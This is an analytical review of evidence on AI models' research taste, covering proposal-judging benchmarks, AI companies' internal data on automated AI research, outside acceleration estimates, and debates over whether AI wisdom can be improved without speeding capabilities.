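Ninety-two pairs are too few to rank the models firmly. The models average 52%, and their scores vary about as much as they would if every model had guessed at random. The best of 19 models guessing at random would also be expected to score about 60%. Fable 5 probably did better than chance, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time. No other model improved in both versions. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers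 is less certain. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without them the researchers' score falls to about 70% while Fable 5 scores 62%.

Some of the models' mistakes clearly arose because they often rewarded proposals for closely answering their question, which judges were instructed to ignore. Fable 5 scored 31% on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from these pairs, five leading models improved by 17 points on average. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69% with the questions shown, not far below the researchers' 76%.

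The models also gave little weight to novelty, which the researchers seem to have valued. In a separate question, Baig and colleagues asked five leading models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. By a rough calculation, always picking the proposal that Opus 4.8 rated as more novel would match the researchers about 70% of the time, while its actual choices matched 55%. This finding is post hoc and may not hold for other researchers. If it does, part of the gap is a difference in priorities, which should be easier to correct than an inability to tell good proposals from bad ones.

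Critics of the comparison point out that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss the proposals and change their scores. Without that step, human agreement was barely better than chance. The benchmark's creators reply that letting a model reason for longer is a more principled way to increase its effort than staging a conversation between copies, and that a capable model should use the time better. They accept that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked.

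Longer reasoning can catch a misreading, but a discussion also lets each person use someone else's knowledge, so the reply only partly answers the objection. A better comparison would be with a researcher working alone. On pairs of proposals that answered different questions and had scores at least two points apart, researchers who were strongly confident agreed with each other 59% of the time before discussion and 79% after it. If mistakes are independent, a researcher working alone would match the post-discussion preferences about 66% of the time. Fable 5 scored 69% on such pairs with the questions shown and 61% with them hidden. So the results don't show that Fable 5 is worse than one researcher who has a few minutes per proposal.

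### Choosing questions and designing studies

Choosing research problems involves coming up with them as well as judging other people's proposals. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics. In their evaluation, called SnyderBench, PhD candidates and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. Both groups judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

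Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every leading model released since January 2026 to Snyder's. The newer models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an unrelated rule divides people into comparable groups. Most of the models did worse than Snyder at choosing questions, and only Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was clearly better. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the evaluation, gives OpenAI's Astra 6.2 a 93% success rate on design, while no OpenAI model passed 50% on questions.

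The choice of baseline explains some of this contrast. Hall and Myers used highly cited papers, which probably asked unusually good questions. Many of those papers are also decades old, so a model could improve on their designs by using newer methods. Hall and Myers found that the human graders did not consistently agree on the quality of questions, and they wonder whether question quality is a meaningful concept in their field. They also suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it. The graders didn't know who had asked each question, so this could explain the result only if they could guess.

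*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) got a different result by comparing models with whole research communities. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025. A judge model then compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026, checking whether a proposal and a paper had the same problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution. Rarer matches counted for more.

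On this measure, other people's 2026 papers covered only 11% to 14% of the average paper's idea. The models' proposals reached about 18% of that human level, and about 26% when Zhong and colleagues compared the works cited. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals didn't come close to closing the gap. Some of the gap may exist because people writing in 2026 could read one another's new work, while the models' library stopped in 2025.

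The models matched the communities' problems far more often than their approaches. A good problem usually has many good approaches, and Zhong and colleagues' measure counts only those that other people also chose, so this result may not contradict SnyderBench, though it seems to. In one example, a human paper reduced the resources needed to run a model by training part of the network to reuse recent components. One AI proposal did nearly the same. Another left the network unchanged and tried to predict which components it would need. That proposal counts as a miss even if it works better.

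The number of human ideas a model matched was also a poor guide to the quality of its proposals. Eleven reviewers rated a sample of proposals and papers without knowing the source. Of the six models, Meta's Llama 4 Scout had matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the highest overall rating, although in one comparison it had matched only about a sixth as many ideas as Llama. Vague or conventional proposals may be easier to match.

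The reviews are better evidence of a real gap. On a scale from 0 to 100, the papers averaged 49 overall and the models' proposals averaged 39, and the difference in expected success was twice as large. Zhong and colleagues conclude that proposals without a human counterpart are mostly weak, rather than good ideas that people have overlooked. Reviewers expected these proposals to succeed less often than the matched ones, but gave both groups almost the same overall rating. The papers also had an advantage because their authors had usually tried the idea before publishing it. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the models' proposals came from AI, and this suspicion may have lowered the scores. Most of the models were small or cheap, and the best available models might do much better.

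Kanke tested stronger models on choosing experiments, which researchers do more often. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five cheap experiments at a time, and ranked them before seeing any results. Another agent then ran every experiment. Three models judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. On one paper, the four larger models all first proposed the same check of the paper's correctness argument, whether they worked alone or in teams.

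The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the judges' top choice in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment the model had written down first worked about as well, and the models usually wrote down obvious follow-ups first. The judges were all models too, and they also favored obvious follow-ups, so some of the agreement may reflect a shared habit rather than good taste.

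### Weaker judgment or weaker measurement

Opus 5 did much better on scored tasks than on judging proposals. It chose experiments about as efficiently as the best human expert on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, but scored 51% on Baig and colleagues' safety proposals. Experts may disagree just as much about which experiment to run first, but this doesn't limit the measurement, because the task's score shows who was right. Companies can also train models far more easily on scored tasks, so we would expect models to be better at them.

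Poor measurement can't explain everything, because some weaknesses can be detected without knowing the right answer. A judge with stable preferences should choose the same proposal whichever one it reads first. In Trehan and Chopra's test, between 12.5% and 28.7% of a model's choices changed with the order. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tested 14 models on 502 questions about research and engineering choices, found the same problem in many of them. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, from the research institute Ai2, found that small changes to a test's setup can produce very different verdicts on whether an idea is new. Fable 5 was among the more consistent models on the safety proposals, and across all 19 models, those less affected by order tended to agree more with researchers.

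Some evidence also suggests that researchers share a taste that models lack. *TIGER* (2026) describes small models trained to predict which research ideas a particular person would prefer. A model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings predicted another's preferences about 75% of the time, almost as well as a model trained on the second researcher's own ratings. Models trained on AI systems' ratings predicted the two researchers' preferences only 46% to 67% of the time, but mostly predicted the other AI systems' preferences well. Two people are a very small sample, and they may have had similar training. Still, the result suggests that research preferences are not mostly noise, because one person's ratings helped predict another's.

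Tests measure judgment better when they include the material needed to make it. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning about questions that experiments can't easily settle. One, which carries 60% of the weight, asks models to rate arguments on topics such as philosophy and risks from advanced AI. The other two test whether a model's beliefs are logically consistent and whether it can reason about unusual decision problems. Cooper and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric for the ratings and checked about 50 arguments especially carefully. Four to six people rated each of these independently, then spent a total of seven or eight hours on discussion.

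A model that guessed would score about 0 on this index. Cooper and colleagues expect a perfect judge of arguments to score only about 85 on the largest test, because human ratings are noisy. That puts the ceiling for the whole index at about 91. Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, and scores have risen steadily since late 2024. One researcher rated nearly all the arguments, so a model's score partly reflects agreement with her. But the rise shows that models can improve at judgments that have no checkable answer, and that a careful enough test can detect the improvement.

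A reader can often find the flaw in an argument by thinking about it, but the value of a research proposal also depends on facts that nobody knows yet, such as whether a technique will generalize. This may be why Opus 5 leads on conceptual reasoning but does no better than chance at judging safety proposals, although the proposal test may be too small to detect its skill. If the difference is real, it is evidence against the view that wisdom and research taste depend largely on the same abilities, since conceptual reasoning is closer to wisdom than choosing experiments is.

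Models are probably worse than good researchers at choosing problems, but these tests can't show how much worse or whether the gap is closing. Scores on the safety proposals show no clear trend. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, five points more than Opus 5 did nine months later. Either models have barely improved at this kind of judgment while improving at nearly everything else, or 92 pairs are too few to show the improvement.

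### Consequences for safety research

Much safety research has no obvious score. Researchers who forecast the risks of systems that don't exist yet, or try to work out whether a model is being deceptive, may not learn the right answer until it is too late to matter. If models keep improving faster on scored tasks, companies will be able to automate the easily measured parts of safety research first, such as weak-to-strong supervision. People will still have to choose which problems are worth working on. Capabilities research needs people for that too, but more of its daily work can be scored.

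A model with Fable 5's accuracy could still help a little. By the earlier calculation, it would pick the better of two proposals about 64% of the time, which is useful if reading proposals costs almost nothing and a bad project takes two people four months. But it may make the same mistakes every time. If it favored direct answers to the question, for example, it would filter out proposals that show the question was badly framed.

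Training a model to do better requires reliable preferences, which are hard to collect. Only about one in six of the original comparisons passed the filter for discussion and strong confidence. Baig and colleagues recommend asking researchers only about their narrow areas of expertise, which should reduce factual disagreements but makes suitable judges harder to find. They intend the 92 pairs mainly for checking whether a training method has improved a model's judgment. Scores are uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so an improvement from 60% to 70% could easily go unnoticed. Whether such a benchmark would speed up capabilities research depends on how well the judgment it rewards carries over to other fields.

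Reviewers in real selection rounds face the same difficulty. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues picked two AI-written proposals from a batch of 40 and entered them in the first round of selection for a safety fellowship. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74, in a field of proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Nobody noticed that a model had written either of them. Baig and colleagues think this partly shows that models can produce good proposals and partly reflects the limits of reviewers who had at most half an hour for each. Reviewers will have even less time for each proposal if models begin to write thousands of them.

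## Data from inside AI companies and interviews with researchers

AI companies can study finished work, whereas reviewers of a proposal have to guess how the project would go. This is possible because researchers who work with AI agents leave transcripts that include the mistakes. Anthropic has used its own transcripts to test whether its models would have made better decisions than its staff did.

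### Choosing the next step in real sessions

For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic collected sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to investigate open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing or why a model scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, the company found a moment when the researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed several Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

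The company found 129 such moments. Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, did so 64% of the time. Each figure is uncertain by eight or nine percentage points either way, so the improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, so the 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgment than the company's researchers. If two equally good researchers each drew their next step at random from the same range of ideas, the second would beat the first 75% of the time when the first's step fell in the worse half of that range, but only 25% of the time when it fell in the better half. We should therefore expect any competent colleague to score well above 50% on a test that includes only the researcher's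 poor choices.

Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher's step was already strong, and their suggestions won only about 20% of the time. On both sets, the models did slightly worse than the imaginary colleague. This comparison is rough because nobody knows how the chosen moments compare with a researcher's ordinary decisions. Anthropic says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison with people and is mainly useful for comparing models over time.

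The judge is another weakness. It had access to the eventual solution, so it could reward a suggestion for resembling that solution even if nothing in the session had pointed that way. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to estimate where they would have led. Claude may also rate suggestions higher when they sound like its own. The strong moments were a check on this. The judge sided with the researcher in about 80% of them, so it doesn't always side with Claude, but it could still have a milder bias. If newer models write more like the judge, that bias would also exaggerate the improvement over time.

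The test measures experimental taste, because the researcher had already picked the problem. Apart from that, it is closer to ordinary research than TasteVal is, since finding out why a run crashed has no score to maximize. The results also suggest that a model could speed up research even if its judgment is no better than the user's. If a researcher could recognize better suggestions, asking Mythos Preview for a second opinion would have improved her next step at nearly two thirds of these detours. But she would also have had to read and reject many worse suggestions when her own plan was fine.

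### How much more work staff get done

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value.

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams. It asked how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

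In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that relied on a different survey of how Anthropic staff used the company's models. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could affect the answers. Respondents to similar surveys had also been poorly calibrated. A poll of 130 people largely solves the problem of sample size, but not the others. Respondents are comparing their productivity with what it would be without AI, though they no longer work that way, and they work for the company that sells the product. For an earlier survey of 132 engineers and researchers, Anthropic recruited through internal channels and direct outreach, which may have reached keen users more easily than reluctant ones.

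Code output may still offer some evidence of how much other work limits research. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with his analysis, starts from the eightfold rise in code. If staff used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, then even instant coding would let them finish only twice as many projects and write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise means either that other work limits research less strictly than this assumes or that much of the new code is less valuable than the old.

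Some of this work is probably worth less. Anthropic says staff now use Claude for exploratory tools and postponed cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but without Claude nobody would have spent that long on them.

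If coding and other work can partly replace each other, the same figure allows a larger gain. Suppose that research output is the square root of the product of coding and other work. Eight times as much code, with no increase in other work, would then produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. This is between the twofold limit and the fourfold gain that staff reported. So even a precise count of code is compatible with quite different gains in research, depending on how far extra experiments can make up for a shortage of thinking.

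### Who sets research directions

Claude's progress has been fastest where someone else has already set the goal. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Choosing goals remains Claude's main weakness, and Anthropic thinks people are better for now at picking problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing a dead end.

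Both Anthropic and OpenAI published more data in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organization uses 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI also says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

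OpenAI also sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. The phases come from *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, in which Ho of Epoch AI proposed a way to track the automation of AI research. Agents did more in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens they wrote. That share is limited evidence of who makes the decisions. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence and the code for the next project thousands of lines, so planning might be a small share of agents' output even if they made half of the company's important decisions. OpenAI's explicit statement that people set its priorities is better evidence that people still make those decisions.

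Agents also need help during the tasks people give them. Over the last six months of OpenAI's data, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The data don't show how many of these interventions corrected poor judgment and how many supplied a missing password or a fact the agent couldn't have known.

A similar division of labor appears in coding. In a study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

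Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their research AI performs, how they divide their compute and how well people oversee agents. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February (杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作*). By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but none of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

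On this scale, AI "leads" a piece of work if it does most of it under human supervision, even if a person provides the high-level instructions. Claude could therefore lead all of the company's research without choosing any research direction. The share of fully autonomous work would be a better measure of problem selection, and that share is zero. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), extrapolates the data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. This is plausible only if models learn to choose directions about as quickly as they learned to carry them out, and the rise from 1% to 26% doesn't show whether they will.

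According to 杨, about 6% of Anthropic's research compute went to safety work in one week of July, compared with about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven research. If that week was typical, a larger share of compute goes to safety in AI-driven research than in the company's research as a whole.

Both companies have an interest in what their data show. OpenAI had announced the research intern as a goal a year earlier and used its own measurements to conclude that it had succeeded. Impressive figures also attract customers and investors, and Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported in November that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's figures also support its chief executive's call for the industry to slow down. But both companies also benefit from telling the public that people remain in charge,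 so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than the same claim from a source with nothing to gain.

### Whether progress needs taste

Anthropic argues that AI would keep speeding up research even if it never developed good taste. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), arrive years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which is work that Claude now does well. People can spend their time setting directions, and each can direct far more work than before. The company calls the result "compounding acceleration".

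If people keep doing all the direction-setting at the old speed while AI speeds up everything else, and neither kind of work can replace the other, then the share of work that is direction-setting limits how much research can speed up overall. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic puts the share at a single-digit percentage.

| Share of work that is setting directions | Output if the rest is 4 times faster | Output if the rest is 10 times faster | Output if the rest is instant |
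|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.8 times | 8.5 times | 50 times |
| 5% | 3.5 times | 6.9 times | 20 times |
| 9% | 3.1 times | 5.5 times | 11 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 3.6 times | 5 times |

If setting directions is less than 10% of the work and AI makes the rest four times as fast, about what the staff reported, output rises at least threefold. Poor taste in AI systems would therefore barely slow a company down at this stage, but it would become a serious obstacle later. If setting directions is 5% of the work and AI makes the rest ten times as fast, people spend a third of their time setting directions. Output could then rise by less than another factor of three, however good the agents become at the rest.

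The argument therefore supports a large acceleration better than it supports one that compounds without end. People could raise the ceiling by learning to give broader instructions, so that one decision covered a month of agents' work instead of a day's. But then the agents would have to make the smaller decisions themselves, which takes experimental taste. So if AI never gets better at judgment, the limit in the table still applies.

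The table also measures a decision's importance by the time it takes. *Does AI speed up research?* argues instead that the best researchers have far better taste than marginal ones, so adding more researchers doesn't raise output in proportion. Taste matters even more as researchers use up the easy ideas. If one researcher's directions are worth five times another's, speeding up the experiments for both keeps that ratio the same but widens the absolute difference. On this view, automation makes good taste more valuable, even if it can also raise output without good taste.

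Anthropic's experience is consistent with this. Its staff now generate far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue, and human review of code has become a bottleneck. With the same compute, choosing among many ideas is harder than choosing among a few. In August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra model, and the compute allocated to that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the difference, so OpenAI's researchers evidently also had plenty of work waiting for compute.

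Major ideas may also contribute more than their rarity suggests. Suppose incremental work doubles efficiency every year and one major idea every five years multiplies it by ten. Over five years, incremental work contributes five doublings and the major idea about 3.3. If AI triples the pace of incremental work but major ideas arrive no faster, progress still speeds up by a factor of about 2.2. Anthropic's argument still holds despite this objection, unless incremental work eventually runs out of improvements to make to the last major idea. The acceleration would then fade until somebody had another one.

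The essay *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* reaches a similar conclusion to Anthropic's without using company data. It accepts that taste and coming up with ideas are hard to automate, and that large projects contain many tasks that are hard to categorize. But it argues that forecasters shouldn't wait for AI to carry out whole research projects, because people and AI can already speed up research together. AI shortens the time between having an idea and learning whether it works. Researchers develop taste by seeing which ideas succeed, so faster feedback might also improve the judgment of the people who still make the decisions.

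Models might also develop good taste. Anthropic says it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce it, but notes that models once couldn't explain jokes or solve linguistic riddles and later learned to do both. *Does AI speed up research?* suggests progress may be slower because developers can't build a training environment in which a model reinvents the history of technology. This objection is weaker for experimental taste than for problem selection, because developers can train experimental taste on logged results.

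### An outside estimate of the acceleration

If progress can speed up while people still choose the research directions, the speedup should already be visible in capability scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available test of this. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

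METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this estimate on Anthropic's version of the ECI, according to a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

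Adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. But METR says this estimate is very uncertain and that other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

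This supports the claim that AI can accelerate research before it can choose research directions, since both companies said in September that people still chose the directions. Better taste may also have contributed, because TasteVal found that the models' experimental taste improved over the same period, and the capability scores can't separate the effects of better choices from those of faster coding. The scores also cover well-specified tasks, so their rate of improvement could double while progress on messier abilities changed little.

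Observers disagree about how much extra productivity it takes to double the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that this would require about ten times the uplift it saw among its staff, or roughly a fortyfold gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes this. It guesses that a fivefold acceleration of labor would be enough, and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Model at about eightfold.

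METR's estimate fits the lower figures better. Staff reported a fourfold gain in March, which could well have grown to fivefold or eightfold by October, but hardly to fortyfold. This assumes that the capability index measures the same kind of progress as the three estimates, and that METR is right about AI's share. Staff may also have overestimated the gain in March, in which case it took even less help from AI to speed up progress.

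Readers can't check the most important part of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could help other AI developers. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. So outsiders can't tell whether METR considered taste as a possible bottleneck or, if it dismissed taste, why.

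Independent access still made a difference in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What researchers expected

The oldest evidence that taste would be hard to automate comes from interviews. In *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), an Epoch AI study, researchers described their work and predicted which parts AI would take over. They considered engineering easier to automate than coming up with ideas, and named reasoning, novelty and reliability as the main difficulties. They expected near-term progress mostly in coding, from better assistants to autonomous agents.

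The interviewed researchers were right about the order. Most of them also predicted that AI systems able to solve the engineering tests of the time would significantly accelerate AI research. Anthropic's models have since scored close to the maximum on a standard software engineering test and on a test of reproducing published results, and METR's assessment suggests that acceleration followed. This supports the view that good taste isn't necessary for an initial speed-up. It is weaker evidence about the later stages, because the researchers were describing bottlenecks in work that people still did mostly by hand. They also had some reason to see the part of their job they valued most as the hardest to replace.

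A year later, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study by METR, noted that experts still disagreed significantly, even though researchers had made some progress in measuring AI's research abilities. At the time, agents looked likely to match people on months-long research projects in under a decade, and some economic models implied that automating research could then compress years of progress into months. Measuring an ability can't settle such a dispute if people disagree about how much that ability contributes to progress, as Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much productivity contributes.

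The AI Futures Project's model uses a ratio of 3.7 between the 99.9th percentile and the median of human research taste. This estimate is based largely on opinion, including a survey of only 12 people. If the ratio were above about 5.3 and the model's other median values stayed the same, taste alone could sustain acceleration.

A sample of 12 answers can't reliably distinguish 3.7 from 5.3. If the typical answer was 3.7 and individual answers commonly differed from it by a factor of three in either direction, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 1.8 to 7.4. Better taste would add little if the true value were near 1.8, but could drive a runaway process if it were near 7.4.

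A larger survey would narrow this interval without making the answers more accurate. Nobody has seen the best researcher and the median one do the same work with the same compute and colleagues, so respondents have to infer taste from careers that also reflect resources and luck. They may all give famous researchers too much credit, or overlook good judgment that prevented failures. Companies could measure taste better by giving several of their own researchers the same problem and the same compute, as TasteVal did with outside experts, and comparing how much of that compute each needed to reach the same result.

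## Arguments over whether wisdom can be advanced without speeding capabilities

People who want wiser AI systems for safety have so far argued about spillover into capabilities more than they have measured it. Much of the argument took place in forum threads and in essays for a 2024 competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, so the positions are often brief and rarely come with data. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, wants AI systems to get better at philosophy and strategy but worries that this would speed up everything else. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discusses whether the wisdom of AI systems must lag behind their skill in coding and science.

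### Good researchers and good philosophers

A commenter on Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of neglected problems in AI safety, wondered whether anyone could make AI systems better at philosophy relative to their overall ability. Philosophers have to reason precisely, notice when they are confused and turn the confusion into useful questions, skills the commenter called "pretty central capabilities-ish-things". Dai agreed that the risk was serious but gave two reasons it might not materialize.

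One argument that wisdom can be advanced without speeding up capabilities is that the people who are best at science, finance or management tend not to be the best philosophers. Its proponent also thinks whole countries, such as China, have become very good at science and engineering while staying behind in philosophy, though funding and institutions could explain that as easily as ability could.

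The observation about individuals is probably true, but it is weak evidence that the skills are separate. Suppose talent for philosophy and talent for research have a correlation of 0.7. Someone at the 99.9th percentile in philosophy would then be at about the 98th percentile in research on average, with only a one in ten chance of reaching the 99.9th. The best philosophers and the best researchers would mostly be different people, even though the two talents largely overlapped.

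Dai himself raised another difficulty, that human specialization may not carry over to AI systems. People specialize partly because a decade spent on philosophy leaves less time for engineering, but an AI system gives up much less by learning both.

Dai's other reason is that philosophy consists of the problems that lack the fast, well-understood methods used in mathematics, science and engineering. People tackle them with a slow, general way of solving problems that nobody can describe properly. Making AI systems better at that slow method should help most with philosophy. But he accepts that other fields contain philosophical parts, and better philosophical reasoning would speed those up too.

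The parts of AI research that need philosophical reasoning may be the important ones. Ruthenis argues in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* that the core of such reasoning is finding concepts that divide a subject into pieces people can study separately. Chemists needed this reasoning to get from phlogiston to molecules and reactions. Once the concepts exist, applying them takes more routine reasoning, even when the calculations are difficult. Ruthenis thinks researchers use philosophical reasoning when they try to work out the basic units of a neural network, and that a start-up needs it to bet on a new approach to AI research. Discoveries of this kind often depend on a few people, whereas several groups tend to reach an ordinary result at about the same time.

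If Ruthenis is right, better philosophical reasoning would help little with most daily work at an AI company, where the concepts are settled, but it might bring about the next advance like the Transformer sooner. Such advances are rare, so nobody would see the spillover in a benchmark until it had happened.

In AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, the philosopher David Manley, who judged the competition, comments that Ruthenis described only one thing philosophers do. He points out that theoretical physicists also argue about which concepts fit their subject. He thinks philosophy begins with questions that evidence could not settle even in principle. On this view, philosophy and research only partly overlap, so a model could become much better at reasoning about what we owe to future people without improving at anything an experiment can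 test.

### Pursuing wisdom instead of intelligence

Leong's *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion* proposes that developers stop aiming for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and aim for similar self-reinforcing growth in wisdom. People and AI systems would produce this growth together, preferably across several organizations. Wisdom could build on itself because a wiser group is better at telling good advice from bad and at noticing which assumptions to question.

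Leong expects work on wise AI advisers to produce fewer gains in capabilities, since the wisest people we know don't all have enormous intellectual power. If AI is similar, developers could build wise advisers on fairly weak models. Leong also expects reckless developers to care less about wisdom than about raw ability, and to be bad at producing wisdom, because the people in the system have to supply some of it at the start.

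Later evidence doesn't support the point about weak models. Leong had already conceded that it seemed less likely to be true given OpenAI's o1, which improved a lot with longer reasoning. Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have also risen as models became more capable overall, though the index measures skill with arguments, which is only part of wisdom.

The point about reckless developers is circular, because they will ignore wisdom work only if it has little spillover into capabilities. A company with no interest in wisdom would still want a training method that made its models choose better experiments, and would copy it. A method tested on weak models may also work on strong ones.

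*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* makes a related case for AI systems that give strategic advice. Building them should require no frightening technical advance, and the world would respond slowly, because few people pay attention to careful analysis even now. An organization that improved its strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%, since so much depends on execution. An adviser could help set priorities in safety research without being able to do the technical work.

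Agents have since made that last assumption outdated. When execution was the bottleneck, there was little labor for better judgment to direct. AI now writes most of the code at some companies and runs many of their experiments, so a better choice of direction would guide a great deal of work. The essay's figure of 0.5% is a guess about ordinary organizations, and it is probably too low for an AI company where people spend more and more of their time choosing what to work on.

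### Whether safety and capabilities are separate fields

Sourbut argues that researchers acquire taste one field at a time, and the transfer tests partly confirm this. If so, training a model to think about ethics or distant risks should teach it almost nothing about learning rates. This is probably the best argument that wisdom can be advanced without speeding up capabilities, but it is weaker for the large part of safety research that consists of experiments on language models.

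A researcher studying how to detect deception in models has to train models, read loss curves and decide which runs get GPU time. An AI system that learned taste from her experiments would be learning about the same things that capabilities researchers study. The boundary between fields therefore separates capabilities research from ethics, forecasting and policy, but not from experimental alignment research.

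Wisdom training that teaches a model nothing about machine learning experiments has limited benefit, because it can't speed up experimental alignment research. To help with that research without also speeding up capabilities research, judgment learned from philosophy would have to transfer to alignment experiments but not to capabilities experiments. None of the transfer tests gives a reason to expect that.

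### Shared habits of thought

The habits on the commenter's list are useful in almost any experiment. The nine-language team, for instance, would need them to interpret mixed results from its filter. A reader commenting on *AI for Epistemics* expects that humanlike metacognition would reduce the careless text that language models produce and would help with both alignment and capabilities.

The few relevant measurements suggest that wisdom and research taste overlap only modestly, at least on scored tasks. Longer thinking brought only an uncertain gain in efficiency on TasteVal, and it improved predictions far less than records of past experiments did. Habits of careful thought may matter more for choosing problems, but no comparable measurement exists for that.

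The amount of spillover may also depend on which kind of wisdom developers aim for. Delaney's *Tentatively against making AIs 'wise'* describes wisdom as the ability to form good views by intuition, and compares it to the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that proposes strong moves at a glance after training on many games. Such a system can recommend a move but can't explain why. As long as people have reason to doubt that AI systems share their aims, Delaney would prefer systems that reason carefully, in steps a person can check, and leave intuitive moral judgments to humans. Manley agrees that clear, checkable reasoning matters more than mysterious insight, but he counts such reasoning as part of wisdom.

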